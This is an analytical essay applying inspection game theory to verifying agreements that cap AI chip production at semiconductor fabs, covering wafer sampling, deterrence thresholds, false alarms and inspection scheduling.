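A threatened penalty deters only to the extent that the operator believes it will be imposed. Shan and Zhuang find that a defender may not carry out a declared threat when retaliation is expensive, or when breaking the promise would do little harm to its reputation, and that more inspection is then needed to deter cheating. AI agreements often have no specified penalty. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, stops at detection and, by its own account, does not specify what response would follow or what response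 would deter cheating. If there is no response, b is zero and the threshold is 100 percent.

### How many wafers would the operator hide?

So far we have assumed that the violation has a fixed size. A real operator can choose how many wafers to hide, and both the gain and the chance of detection depend on that number.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that a rational violator takes the route where detection is least likely, so the weakest check roughly sets the detection probability of the whole regime. The paper assumes that no other practical consideration would lead the violator to take more risk. But an operator who chooses the size of the violation has a reason to take more risk, because the smallest violation, though the hardest to detect, also brings the least gain.

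Let f be the fraction of wafers that the inspector samples, and v the operator's gain from each mislabeled wafer. If the operator mislabels r wafers, they all escape with probability of about (1 − f)^r, and the operator gains vr. Otherwise the inspector finds at least one, and the operator gets none of the gain and loses b. The expected payoff is

(1 − f)^r × (b + vr) − b.

An operator who hides nothing gets 0. The operator gains by cheating if the product of the first two factors is larger than b for some number of wafers.

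Adding one more wafer to r existing ones multiplies that product by

(1 − f) × (1 + v/(b + vr)).

The factor 1 − f is the same for every wafer. The other factor shrinks as r grows, because the operator has more to lose. Discovery brings the penalty and also wipes out the gain from all the wafers already hidden. Each additional wafer is therefore less attractive than the one before. The product (1 − f)^r(b + vr) is log-concave, because its logarithm, r ln(1 − f) + ln(b + vr), is the sum of a straight line and a curve that bends downward.

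If the first wafer doesn't pay, then, no larger number does either. The inspector needs only to make (1 − f)(b + v) no larger than b, which means

f ≥ v/(b + v).

This is the deterrence threshold applied to a violation of one wafer. The result also holds for the exact formula, because the exact chance of a miss falls slightly faster with each additional wafer than (1 − f)^r does.

Suppose the penalty equals the gain from 100 wafers, or 6,000 dies. The inspector must sample at least 1/101 of the month's output, which rounds up to 100 of the 10,000 wafers. The table shows the operator's expected payoff with that sample and with one half as large, in units of the gain from one wafer.

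| Wafers hidden | Expected payoff, 50 sampled | Expected payoff, 100 sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | −0.01 |
| 10 | +4.6 | −0.5 |
| 50 | +16.7 | −9.2 |
| 100 | +21.2 | −26.8 |
| 200 | +10.1 | −59.8 |
| 300 | −11.1 | −80.4 |

If the inspector samples only 50 wafers, the operator does best by hiding about 100. The inspector catches this violation 39 percent of the time, but the operator's expected gain still equals the value of 21 wafers. Hiding a single wafer would carry only a half-percent chance of detection but would gain the operator almost nothing.

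A sample slightly smaller than 100 does limited harm. If the inspector samples 90 wafers, the operator does best by mislabeling 11, for an expected gain of about half a wafer. But if a check recognises a mislabeled wafer only half the time, and errors are independent, the required sample rises from 100 to 199.

A detection goal set for one quantity can leave it profitable to hide smaller quantities. Checking 296 wafers gives a 95 percent chance of catching an operator who hides 100. If the penalty equals the gain from 6 wafers, this deters the operator from hiding 100. But an operator who hides 27 is caught only 56 percent of the time and expects to gain the value of about 9 wafers. The 296 checks deter every quantity only if the penalty is worth at least 33 wafers.

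### When deterring the first wafer is not enough

The result depends on each wafer being worth no more than the one before. An operator who needs a certain number of chips for a project may get nothing from a smaller number. Suppose the operator gains nothing until it has hidden 100 wafers, and the gain then equals the penalty. Hiding one wafer would be pointless even without inspections, so its absence doesn't show that the inspection works. The inspector has to deter the 100-wafer violation, which requires a detection probability of 50 percent, and about 70 samples are enough to reach it.

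This takes fewer samples than the proportional gain did, because the operator cannot switch to a smaller violation. It also leaves less room for error. An inspector who samples 60 wafers instead of 70 has a 45 percent chance of detecting the violation, and the operator hides the full 100.

Between these cases, larger hoards may be worth more per chip. If the gain rises with the square of the number of wafers, and 100 wafers are again worth as much as the penalty, the inspector must sample 81. The most tempting violation is then about 200 wafers, so an inspector who planned for the goal quantity of 100 would have planned for too small a violation.

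In nuclear safeguards, the lump is the goal quantity of 8 kilograms of plutonium. AI chips are probably closer to the proportional case, because there is no minimum number of extra chips needed to speed up a training run or run more copies of a model. Even a few hundred help. When the goal quantity is worth as much as the penalty, the proportional case requires the larger sample, so an inspector who doesn't know which case applies can sample 100 wafers and deter both.

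The formula also assumes that a detected operator can't use the undeclared dies. If the chips have already gone to a hidden data centre, the operator incurs the penalty but keeps the gain. With a penalty worth 100 wafers, an operator who hides 150 then has a net gain of at least 50 even if detection is certain, so no amount of sampling can deter the violation. The inspector has to check wafers before they leave the plant, or the agreement has to set a penalty that grows with the number of wafers hidden.

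### What whole lots cost the inspector

If the inspector draws whole lots, an operator who fills one with mislabeled wafers gains 25 times as much as from mislabeling a single wafer, with the same chance of being caught. The first full lot brings 25v, so with a penalty of 100v, cheating stops paying at a detection probability of 25/125, or 20 percent. The inspector must therefore open 80 of the 400 lots and check all 2,000 wafers in them, compared with 100 wafers when drawing them singly.

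The extra 1,900 checks achieve almost nothing. A random sample of 100 wafers comes from about 89 different lots, so the inspector opens nearly as many carriers under either plan. Taking one wafer from each of 100 lots would also deter cheating at any quantity. If the operator could run only whole forbidden lots, one wafer from each of 80 lots would be enough.

If the inspector draws too few whole lots, the operator can profit from a violation much larger than the goal quantity. Suppose the inspector opens 8 lots and checks all 200 wafers in them, twice as many checks as it takes to deter every violation when wafers are drawn singly. The operator does best by falsifying about 40 lots, a tenth of the month's output. The inspector detects this 57 percent of the time, but the operator expects to gain the value of about 370 wafers. The plan is weaker than its 7.8 percent chance of detecting four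 false lots suggests, because an operator facing so little risk would gain more by falsifying more lots.

### Does the model presume guilt?

Avenhaus writes that arms control officials, administrators and political scientists often complain that analysts assume a state might break an agreement it has ratified. A government that opens its fabs to inspectors could be offended by calculations of how many wafers it would hide.

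*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) quotes Grümm's 1983 reply that airport security has to assume any bag might contain something forbidden, without suspecting any particular passenger. The comparison explains why an inspector should treat everyone alike, but not quite why a model has to include a cheater.

Avenhaus's more direct answer is that to show compliance is an equilibrium, an analyst has to show that the operator would lose by departing from it, which requires working out what each departure would bring. In the fab example, the claim that 100 samples are enough rests on the negative payoffs in the table. An analyst who refused to consider hidden wafers couldn't tell whether 100 samples were too few, enough or too many. If the inspection is adequate, the model predicts that the operator will comply.

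This seems enough to answer the charge that the model presumes guilt. A harder political problem is that the calculation depends on the operator's gain from cheating and loss if caught, which differ between states. For example, there might be two fabs of the size in the running example, where one operator would lose as much if caught as it gains from 10 mislabeled wafers, and the other as much as it gains from 1,000. The inspector can deter both by sampling 910 wafers at the first fab and 10 at the second. Splitting the 920 checks equally would treat the states alike, but the first operator could then expect to profit by hiding about 11 wafers. To save checks by sampling the fabs unequally, the inspector would have to say openly that one state has more reason to cheat.

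Avenhaus and Krieger describe a dispute of this kind at the IAEA. For a single state, choosing the payoffs is equivalent to choosing a required detection probability, so officials can specify the probability, a technical figure, without stating the political judgment behind it. This doesn't work for several states with different incentives. When administrators tried it anyway, the American statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem". An agency can still apply one standard to every state, but it has to set that standard for the state most tempted to cheat, which in this example means 1,820 checks instead of 920.

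### Payoffs that nobody can measure

Avenhaus and Krieger concede that in many applications an analyst can estimate the payoffs "only very roughly or not at all". No market sets a price on what a secret stock of 6,000 AI chips is worth to a government, or on how much the government would suffer from exposure. The objection is serious, but it affects some conclusions more than others.

The best way to draw the sample doesn't depend on the payoffs b and d. If the operator can put mislabeled wafers anywhere, an inspector with a fixed budget should draw single wafers at random, because that is best for every number of hidden wafers. Similarly, Avenhaus and Krieger find that in several inspection games about timing, the inspector's best plan against a determined cheater is still an equilibrium plan when the operator prefers to comply. The inspector can therefore use it without knowing which the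 operator prefers.

The required number of checks depends only on the ratio of the payoffs. If the penalty for exposure and the value of the chips both doubled, the required sample would stay the same. Analysts who can agree only on a range for the ratio can plan for the end where cheating is most tempting. If the penalty is worth somewhere between 50 and 200 wafers, the required sample is between 50 and 197, and a sample of 197 deters the operator throughout the range.

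The disadvantage of a wide range depends on how the cheater's gain accumulates. Here the ratio is the gain from 100 wafers divided by the penalty.

| Gain from 100 wafers ÷ penalty | Threshold for hiding 100 | Sample if the gain comes only at 100 | Sample if each wafer adds equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 50% | 70 | 100 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 237 | 910 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 452 | 5,000 |

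If the gain comes all at once, raising the ratio from 1 to 100 increases the sample only about six and a half times. The chance of missing all 100 wafers falls exponentially as the inspector checks more, so the required sample grows with the logarithm of 1 + d/b. An inspector can therefore allow for a very uncertain ratio with a moderate amount of extra checking. If each wafer adds equally to the gain, the same change in the ratio increases the sample fifty times, to half the plant's output, because the inspector has to deter hiding even a single wafer, and the chance of missing one wafer doesn't fall exponentially. AI chips probably resemble this second case, so uncertainty about the payoffs is a bigger problem for a fab inspector than for a nuclear one.

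This is also a reason not to aim for the smallest sufficient sample. Avenhaus and Krieger call an inspection system effective if compliance is the operator's equilibrium strategy, and an inspection plan efficient if it achieves this at the lowest cost. With a penalty worth 100 wafers, a sample of 100 is efficient, but an operator who hides one wafer expects to lose only a hundredth of that wafer's value, so cheating becomes profitable if the penalty turns out to be worth 90 wafers.

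An inspector can avoid estimating the ratio by working backward from the budget. With 200 single-wafer checks a month, cheating doesn't pay if the penalty is worth more than 49 wafers, or 2,940 dies. Governments could then judge whether the sanctions they are prepared to impose would cost the operator more than the value of 2,940 chips, without agreeing on an exact figure for either.

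## False alarms and announcing the inspection plan in advance

If an inspection plan is fixed, a heavier penalty can only make cheating less attractive, but inspectors respond to incentives too. An inspector who is confident that the operator complies gains little by checking, and an operator who notices that checks are becoming less frequent has a reason to cheat again. False alarms make the problem worse because they mean that inspecting an honest fab can do harm. An inspector can break this cycle by announcing a plan in advance, provided the operator believes that the inspector will carry it out.

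### Why some passengers keep cheating

In Avenhaus's model of ticket checks, each check costs the transport company money, but the company keeps the fines. If it checked nobody, nobody would buy a ticket. If it checked everybody, everybody would buy one, and the company could save money by stopping the checks. Neither side can settle on one course of action, so in equilibrium both randomise:

inspection rate = fare ÷ fine

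cheating rate = cost of a check ÷ fine.

The company checks tickets at the rate that makes passengers indifferent between buying a ticket and dodging the fare, and passengers dodge at the rate that makes the company indifferent between checking and not checking. Each side's rate therefore depends on what the other side could gain or lose.

Suppose a ticket costs 3 euros, the fine is 60 euros and a check costs 1.50 euros. The company checks 5 percent of passengers, and 2.5 percent of passengers dodge the fare. Passengers still pay 3 euros each on average, because the fines exactly equal the unpaid fares. The fines also equal the cost of the checks.

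Avenhaus adds that some passengers own a monthly pass but have left it at home. Including them in the model makes no significant difference to the results. An honest mistake at a fab is harder to ignore, because it may lead the inspector to accuse a government of breaking a treaty.

### Do heavier fines reduce cheating?

If the fine in this example doubles to 120 euros, the inspection rate falls to 2.5 percent and the cheating rate to 1.25 percent. Cheating falls only because the company keeps the larger fine, which makes catching a cheater more valuable. If the extra 60 euros went to the treasury instead, the company would still halve its inspections, but the cheating rate would stay at 2.5 percent.

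*The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis 1989) made the second case famous with a game between drivers and the police. Drivers prefer to speed only if no police are around. The police prefer to enforce the limit only if drivers are speeding, since enforcement takes effort. In the only equilibrium, drivers speed just often enough to make the police indifferent between enforcing the limit and not, and this frequency depends only on the payoffs to the police. A heavier penalty for speeding therefore leaves speeding unchanged and reduces enforcement.

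Tsebelis accepts that drivers might slow down at first. The police would then relax, and drivers would speed up again until both sides were back in equilibrium. Rewards for obeying the law fail for the same reason. He calls the opposite view the Robinson Crusoe fallacy because it treats a thinking opponent like the weather. Crusoe had only nature to deal with until he found another person's footprint.

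For a fab agreement, this would mean that tougher sanctions would not increase compliance. An agreement could reduce cheating only by making checks more accurate or by changing the inspector's payoffs, for example by making checks cheaper or detection more rewarding. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) analyses a version in which an inspection recognises a violation with probability λ. Both the cheating rate and the inspection rate are inversely proportional to λ, so an inspector whose checks miss half the violations faces twice as much cheating as one whose checks miss none. Heavier fines do reduce cheating in this version, because the inspector collects them.

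Tsebelis's result has attracted many replies. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds the game using findings from studies conducted mainly in the United Kingdom, and concludes that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all, though less reliably than incentives for obeying the law. In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) answers that his result also holds in two other models, one where neither side knows the other's payoffs for certain and one where each side has more than two options.

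The result depends heavily on the inspector being free to inspect less. An inspector who must inspect at a fixed rate can't respond to a heavier penalty by cutting back, so the penalty deters cheating as usual.

### Thieves and inspectors in the laboratory

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested the claim on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants earned money in a quiz, and half of them could then steal from one another. A successful theft gave the thief 5 points and took 10 from the victim. Each potential thief faced one inspector, who could spend 5 points to check and received 10 for catching a thief. The punishment was 6 points for half of the 30 rounds and 25 for the other half, with the order reversed in some sessions.

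The inspector's reward stayed at 10 points throughout, so the experiment tested Tsebelis's version. In equilibrium, half of the potential thieves should steal at either level of punishment, while inspection should fall by 63 percentage points, from 83 percent to 20, as the punishment rises. Rauhut (2006), in *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game*, estimates instead that the heavier punishment reduced theft by 21 percentage points and inspection by only 15.

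The thieves were responding sensibly to inspectors who were slow to adjust. Inspectors checked less often than the 83 percent needed to make stealing unprofitable under the light punishment, and more often than the 20 percent needed under the heavy one. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people do not reason as far ahead as the theory requires. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) finds that people learn only slowly. An inspectorate with years of experience might come closer to the equilibrium than students do in 30 rounds, so an agreement shouldn't depend on its inspectors being slow to cut back on inspections.

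*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026), a more recent experiment, raises a different doubt. It put 675 people into groups of three. One member could take 1,500 points meant for a charity, and another chose the probability of catching the taker, from 25 to 85 percent, with higher probabilities costing more. The taker knew the penalty but not the probability. Depending on the group, the penalty was set by the third member, by the person who chose the probability, or by a random draw.

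When a person had chosen the penalty, enforcers tended to monitor more at higher penalties, the opposite of what Tsebelis predicts. But Friehe and colleagues attribute this to a wish to prevent harm and punish offenders, whereas Tsebelis's police weigh enforcement against its cost. The result shows that enforcers don't always monitor less when the penalty is heavy, but it doesn't refute his argument for enforcers who do weigh that cost.

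The takers' beliefs matter more for inspection design. About a third expected more monitoring at higher penalties, another third expected less, and the average belief hardly changed with the penalty. They guessed the enforcer's choice correctly in only 28 to 42 percent of cases, depending on how the penalty was set. Heavier penalties reduced taking, but the takers could not work out the chance of being caught from the penalty alone. An inspector who wants a high detection probability to deter the operator therefore has to tell the operator about it.

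### When inspecting an honest fab can do harm

Avenhaus adds false alarms to the arms-control game by giving both sides a loss when an inspection signals a violation that did not happen.

| Outcome | Inspector's payoff | Operator's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance, no alarm | 0 | 0 |
| Compliance, false alarm | −e | −g |
| Cheating, detected | −a | −b |
| Cheating, undetected | −c | d |

The inspector minds a false alarm less than a detected violation, and a detected violation less than an undetected one, so e is smaller than a, and a is smaller than c. The operator loses less from a false alarm than from being caught, so g is smaller than b. Let α be the false alarm probability and P the detection probability. Suppose each side acts without knowing the other's decision.

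This game has no equilibrium in which the operator is certain to comply. If the inspector were sure that the operator was complying, an inspection could only produce a false alarm, with an expected loss of eα. The inspector would do better not to inspect, and the operator could then cheat and gain d. There is also no equilibrium in which the operator is certain to cheat, provided inspection is good enough to deter cheating, because the inspector would always inspect and the operator would then prefer to comply.

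So the operator cheats just often enough to make the inspector indifferent. By inspecting, the inspector risks eα if the operator complies and gains (c − a)P if the operator cheats, since detection turns a loss of c into a loss of a. Balancing the two gives

probability of cheating = eα/(eα + (c − a)P).

Suppose the inspector loses 1 from a false alarm, 5 from a detected violation and 15 from an undetected one. With the false alarm probability set at 5 percent, the difference statistic had a 94 percent chance of detecting an operator who hid 6,000 dies by shaving every lot. Under these assumptions, the operator cheats in about 0.5 percent of months. If the inspector's loss from a false alarm rises from 1 to 4, the operator cheats in 2.1 percent of months.

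The operator's payoffs b, d and g don't appear in the formula, so Tsebelis's conclusion holds here too. If the operator would gain as much from undetected cheating as it would lose if caught, and would lose a fifth as much from a false alarm, the inspector inspects in 53 percent of months. Doubling the penalty for real violations reduces this to 36 percent but leaves the probability of cheating at 0.5 percent.

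If inspections caused no false alarms and had no other downside, an inspector would have no reason to stop inspecting an honest operator. That is why compliance could be certain above the simple deterrence threshold, d/(b + d).

### Moving first

Avenhaus then changes the rules. The inspector always inspects, but chooses how sensitive the inspection should be and announces this before the operator decides. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. An operator who knows the announced plan complies if the expected loss from false alarms is smaller than the expected loss from cheating, which means

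P > (d + gα)/(b + d).

This is the simple threshold plus a small allowance for the fact that an honest operator suffers from inspections too.

A more sensitive inspection raises both α and P. At α = 0 the inspector never raises an alarm, so P is also zero and the operator cheats. As α rises, P usually climbs steeply and then levels off. P reaches the required level at some value α₀. The operator cheats below α₀, complies above it, and is indifferent at α₀.

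In the case where the operator takes 15 dies from each of 400 lots, the inspector can set the false-alarm probability α by moving the alarm limit on the difference statistic. We again assume that a false alarm harms the operator a fifth as much as being caught. The table gives the indifference point for a monthly inspection of 40 lots.

| Gain if undetected : loss if detected | Alarm limit (dies) | Detection probability | α₀ | One false alarm about every |
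|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 6,000 | 50% | 0.08% | 106 years |
| 4 : 1 | 4,400 | 80% | 1.0% | 8 years |
| 10 : 1 | 3,460 | 91% | 3.4% | 2½ years |
| 20 : 1 | 2,820 | 95% | 6.8% | 15 months |

Heavier penalties are useful again. They don't reduce cheating, which is already zero, but they let the inspector deter it with fewer false alarms.

The inspector also has to consider other ways of cheating. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) defines α₀ using the best available test against the worst violation. The table's limits would not deter an operator who can empty four lots, because a sample of 40 lots usually misses all four. To deter that operator when the gain equals the loss, the inspector would have to set the limit so low that an honest fab would set off the alarm in 28 percent of months. Sampling more lots would work much better.

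### Why comply when indifferent?

At α₀ the operator does equally well by cheating or complying, but in equilibrium the operator complies. If the operator cheated at α₀ with any positive probability, the inspector could secure compliance by announcing a slightly higher α, and would lose almost nothing by doing so. But half that increase would also be enough, and so would a quarter of it, so the inspector would have no best plan and there would be no equilibrium. Only if the operator is certain to comply at α₀ does the inspector have a best plan, which is to announce α₀.

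If the inspector moves first and announces a plan that deters cheating, its expected loss is always lower than when both sides choose at the same time, given the same α and P. In the example with a 5 percent false alarm probability, the loss falls from 0.079 to 0.05.

A real inspector should still aim above α₀. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, found that participants' compliance changed less sharply than their model predicted. A margin need not add many false alarms. In the second row of the table, lowering the alarm limit from 4,400 to 4,000 dies raises the detection probability from 80 to 85 percent and the false alarm probability from 1.0 to 1.8 percent.

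### Public rules and a secret draw

Avenhaus and Okada say that various international safeguards systems already use the leadership principle. In their model, the inspector announces a test procedure, which is a rule for which observations will raise an alarm. For a fab, the inspector would have to announce how many wafers or lots it will check each month, which checks they will get, and how large a discrepancy will raise an alarm. If the inspector can choose between quick and slow checks, it should also tell the operator how many of each it will do.

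The draw itself and the choice of which wafers get the slow check have to stay secret until the operator has committed to the records.

Before the month begins, the inspector could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the random number that will select the sample, and reveal the number once the inspection is over. Anyone could then check that the inspector drew the sample as promised. The inspector would have to guard the number closely until revealing it, because an operator who obtained it could avoid every check.

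### Can an inspectorate keep its promise?

Once the operator has decided to comply, the inspector would rather skip the inspection. The plan deters cheating only if the operator believes the inspector will carry it out anyway.

If budget cuts meant the inspectorate could afford only half of the 100 checks that deterred cheating in the earlier example, the operator would again gain by hiding wafers. The operator would probably notice the shortfall, because it sees how many wafers the inspectors pull. The other parties to the agreement might not, so they should receive the monthly counts. The inspectorate's promise to carry out its plan would be more believable if its funding were agreed for several years, or came from a fee on each wafer produced, than if it depended on an annual vote.

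The temptation to ignore alarms may be harder to resist. If the announced plan works, the operator always complies, so every alarm is false. An inspectorate that knows this will be inclined to dismiss an awkward result, especially at a fab in a powerful state. But if the operator expects the inspectorate to dismiss alarms, the true detection probability is much lower than the announced one, and cheating may again be worth the risk.

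Heavy penalties could make inspectors still more reluctant to accuse a fab, because a person who fears accusing an innocent party may demand stronger evidence when the punishment is severe. Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel (2014) ran a laboratory experiment on how the size of fines, uncertainty about guilt and aversion to each kind of error affect such decisions, reported in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*.

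An agreement could reduce the inspector's discretion by making the first response to an alarm automatic and mild, such as a recount of the affected lots with no public accusation. False alarms would then do less harm to both sides. Sanctions would follow only if the recount confirmed a violation, so the penalty for cheating could stay as high as before.

### A transposed wafer number

Suppose an agreement caps the output of AI chips, and a fab makes its permitted number alongside phone processors. A clerk correcting the records swaps two wafer numbers by mistake, so the records list an authorised AI wafer as a phone wafer and a phone wafer as an AI wafer. If an inspector draws the AI wafer, it looks exactly like one deliberately mislabeled to hide undeclared production.

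Assume this happens five times a month among the 10,000 wafers, and the inspector checks 200 drawn at random. Any alarm leads to an inquiry that establishes whether the operator has hidden wafers. The inspector could announce that a single mismatch will raise an alarm, or could allow one mismatch and raise the alarm at the second.

| Announced rule | False alarm probability | Alarm if 100 wafers are hidden |
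|---|---|---|
| One mismatch | 9.6% | 88% |
| Two mismatches | 0.4% | 62% |

The first rule produces a false alarm at an honest fab about once a year, which few governments would tolerate for long. The second does so only about once in 22 years, but it is also less likely to detect small violations. If the penalty is worth 100 wafers, an operator's best choice under the second rule is to hide about 27, which carries a 13 percent chance of an alarm and an expected gain of about 10 wafers. Under the first rule, the same operator would lose on average by hiding any number.

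The inspector might instead keep the first rule and let the operator explain a mismatch as a swapped label by producing the other swapped wafer. But a cheating operator could prepare for this by recording one phone wafer as an AI wafer, then presenting it as the counterpart of whichever hidden wafer the inspector found. The operator would give up one wafer of its permitted output and have one mismatch excused, much as under the second rule.

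A deadline works better. The operator may correct the records until the inspector draws the sample, and any mismatch found after that raises an alarm. If the operator's own review finds four of the five errors, the false alarm probability falls to 2 percent, or about one false alarm every four years, and the chance of an alarm when 100 wafers are hidden is still 87 percent. An honest operator has good reason to review the records carefully, because false alarms hurt it too. A cheating operator can't correct the false records without declaring the hidden wafers.

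## Cheating in one campaign or a little at a time

An inspectorate with several fabs to cover might visit each one only in some months. The operator then has to decide when to hide wafers as well as where. He could make the 100 undeclared wafers in a single month (a campaign) or eight or nine a month for a year (a trickle).

Suppose the inspector can make 1,200 reliable checks a year. The inspector draws single wafers at random from the month's finished output before the dies leave the plant. The operator doesn't know in advance which months the inspector will choose.

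| Schedule | Detection of a one-month campaign | Detection of a year-long trickle |
|---|---|---|
| 100 checks every month | 64% | 63% |
| 400 checks in each of three random months | 25% | 64% |

Inspecting heavily in only three months has the same weakness as opening a few lots and checking everything inside. A visit in the right month would almost certainly expose the campaign, but there is a three-in-four chance that the inspector visits in the wrong months.

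With a visit every month, spreading the cheating out hardly changes the chance of detection, but it increases what the operator keeps. A campaign yields either all of its wafers or none, and the operator keeps 37 on average. An operator caught halfway through a trickle has already shipped the earlier months' dies, so the average for a trickle is about 60. If the penalty is worth 100 wafers, the expected loss is 27 wafers for the campaign and only 3 for the trickle. Even the trickle has an expected loss because 100 checks a month are enough to make cheating unprofitable in each month.

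### Two periods and one visit

A fab's operator will almost certainly notice each inspection, so he can count the visits and adjust his plans. Melvin Dresher analysed this situation in 1962, in what Avenhaus and Krieger call the earliest known inspection game over time. In his game, the inspector has a fixed number of visits to distribute over a larger number of periods. The operator can cheat in at most one period, and the inspector catches him only by visiting in that period.

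The smallest version of the game has two periods and one visit. Suppose the operator gains 1 by cheating undetected, loses 1 if caught, and gets 0 by complying. Let p be the probability that the inspector visits in the first period.

If the operator cheats in the first period, his expected payoff is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. If he waits, there is a probability p that the inspector uses the only visit in the first period, and the operator can then safely cheat in the second and gain 1. Otherwise the inspector will visit in the second period, so the operator complies and gets 0. The expected payoff from waiting is therefore p.

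The inspector wants to minimize the operator's expected payoff from the better of these two options, which means making the two payoffs equal. That happens when 1 − 2p = p, so p is 1/3, and the operator expects 1/3 from either option. The inspector comes early less than half the time because an early visit leaves the second period unguarded.

In equilibrium the operator also cheats in the first period with probability 1/3. He gets away with cheating 4 times in 9, gets caught once in 9, and complies in both periods 4 times in 9. If the operator couldn't see the visit, the inspector would choose each period half the time, and the operator would gain nothing on average by cheating. Avenhaus and Krieger show that seeing the visits helps the operator whenever there are fewer visits than periods.

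A heavier penalty shrinks the operator's advantage without removing it. If the penalty for capture is b instead of 1, the inspector visits in the first period with probability 1/(2 + b), and the operator's expected gain is also 1/(2 + b). With a penalty ten times the gain, both equal 1/12. Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that the inspector has no deterring strategy in this game, since there is always some chance of an early visit that leaves the second period uninspected.

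They also solve the game for visits that sometimes miss a violation. If visits miss so many that the operator gains on average by cheating even when the inspector is there, the operator is certain to cheat in some period, and the inspector can only spread the visits evenly. When the operator would lose as much if caught as it would gain if not, this happens once a visit misses more than half of violations. An inspector who opened 8 whole lots on each visit would miss more than half against an operator who filled four lots, and no schedule of visits could make up for those misses.

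### Several violations with different rewards

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends Dresher's game by letting the operator cheat in several periods and gain a different amount each time. The game ends if he is caught, but he keeps his earlier gains. The penalty is b times the reward he was trying to get.

Let n now be the number of periods left, m the number of visits left, and k the number of times the operator still intends to cheat. Let w(n, m, k) be his expected gain from that point on, and R the reward for his next success. One period can turn out in four ways, with these payoffs to the operator:

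| | Operator complies | Operator cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | w(n − 1, m − 1, k) | −bR |
| Inspector stays away | w(n − 1, m, k) | R + w(n − 1, m, k − 1) |

The game is recursive because three of the four outcomes lead to a shorter game of the same kind. In the shortest games, the operator cheats freely if no visits are left and complies if there are as many visits as periods. Starting from these solutions, one can solve the two-period games, then the three-period games, and so on.

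Von Stengel also finds a formula that avoids the repeated calculation. If R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ are the rewards for the first, second and later successes, then

operator's expected gain = [R₁C(n − 1, m) + R₂C(n − 2, m) + … + RₖC(n − k, m)]/s(n, m)

probability of a visit in the next period = s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m),

where s(n, m) is the sum of C(n, j)bᵐ⁻ʲ for j from 0 to m. For two periods and one visit, s is 2 + b, which gives the earlier answer.

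In a year of 12 months with six visits and equal stakes, the inspector comes in the first month with probability 41 percent. The next table compares an operator who gains 1 from each success with one who divides a total prize of 1 into equal parts.

| Months in which the operator intends to cheat | Expected gain, each success worth 1 | Expected gain, total prize of 1 divided equally |
|---|---|---|
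| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.05 |

An operator who can gain the same amount each time should plan to cheat repeatedly, though the third and later attempts add little. If the total gain is fixed, he should take it all at once. The weights C(n − 1, m), C(n − 2, m) and so on keep falling, because he can collect a later reward only if he wasn't caught in the earlier attempts. Splitting the total therefore leaves him worse off, even though it also splits the penalty. If the penalty were the same for any amount, splitting would be worse still, since he would risk the full penalty on each part.

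Avenhaus and Krieger describe a similar result by Hohzaki for a smuggler who can carry contraband across a strait in portions over several days. If a patrol is as likely to notice a small load as a large one, the smuggler should take everything in one trip or stay at home. A fab inspector who samples wafers is more likely to notice a large amount than a small one, which is why the trickle did no worse than the campaign when the inspector came every month.

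Some cheaters must divide the work. Von Stengel gives the example of a series of nuclear material thefts in which the last piece needed for a bomb brings the largest reward. If an operator needed three successful months before the chips were worth anything, his expected gain in the chip example would fall from 0.18 to 0.03. Even that figure assumes a lenient penalty. The penalty is proportional to the reward, so an operator caught in either of the first two months would lose only the chance to continue.

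### Why the inspector needn't know what he missed

The probability of a visit does not depend on k or on any of the rewards, so an inspector who stayed away in March can choose April's probability without knowing whether the operator cheated in March. This matters because the recursion assumes that both sides learn what happened in every period, which is unrealistic when nobody inspected.

Two cases are easy to understand. If the operator wanted to cheat only once and has already done so, nothing the inspector does afterwards matters, so the inspector may as well act as if the violation were still to come. If the operator wants to cheat as often as possible, complying in an unvisited month only loses him a chance to cheat, and the game that follows is the same as if he had cheated. Von Stengel proves that the inspector's strategy is the same in all the cases between these two, but says he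 has no simple intuitive explanation.

The result depends on the penalty being proportional to the reward. Von Stengel proves that under any other rule the best inspection probability would depend on how many more violations the operator planned. Real sanctions probably aren't exactly proportional, so a fab inspector could treat the formula as an approximation.

### When the visits run out

Announcing the plan helps the inspector here, as it did for a single inspection. In von Stengel's version, the inspector commits to the same probabilities as before and lets a public random device, such as a roulette wheel, decide in each period whether to inspect. The operator then complies as long as any visits remain and cheats once they have run out. In the two-period game he cheats 1/3 of the time, down from 5/9 without the announcement, though his expected gain stays at 1/3.

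If the operator wants to cheat once for a gain of 1, his expected gain under an announced plan is the chance that the inspector uses up the visits before the year ends. With six visits in 12 months and a penalty equal to the gain, this chance is 18 percent. With a penalty ten times the gain, it is about 1 in 6,800. The deterrence threshold is then 9.1 percent, so the inspector needs to visit in the first month with a probability of about 9 percent, and six visits almost always last the year.

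In *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections*, a talk at an IAEA symposium, Krieger and Avenhaus (2018) compared a fixed number of visits with a plan that fixes only the average number, and said that the fixed number had no deterrent effect in their model. Their standard for effectiveness, that compliance be the equilibrium strategy, seems too strict, because six visits would fail it even when the operator's chance is 1 in 6,800. Their objection to a fixed number is much stronger when visits are scarce. With one visit a year, every fab is free to cheat from the day the inspector leaves.

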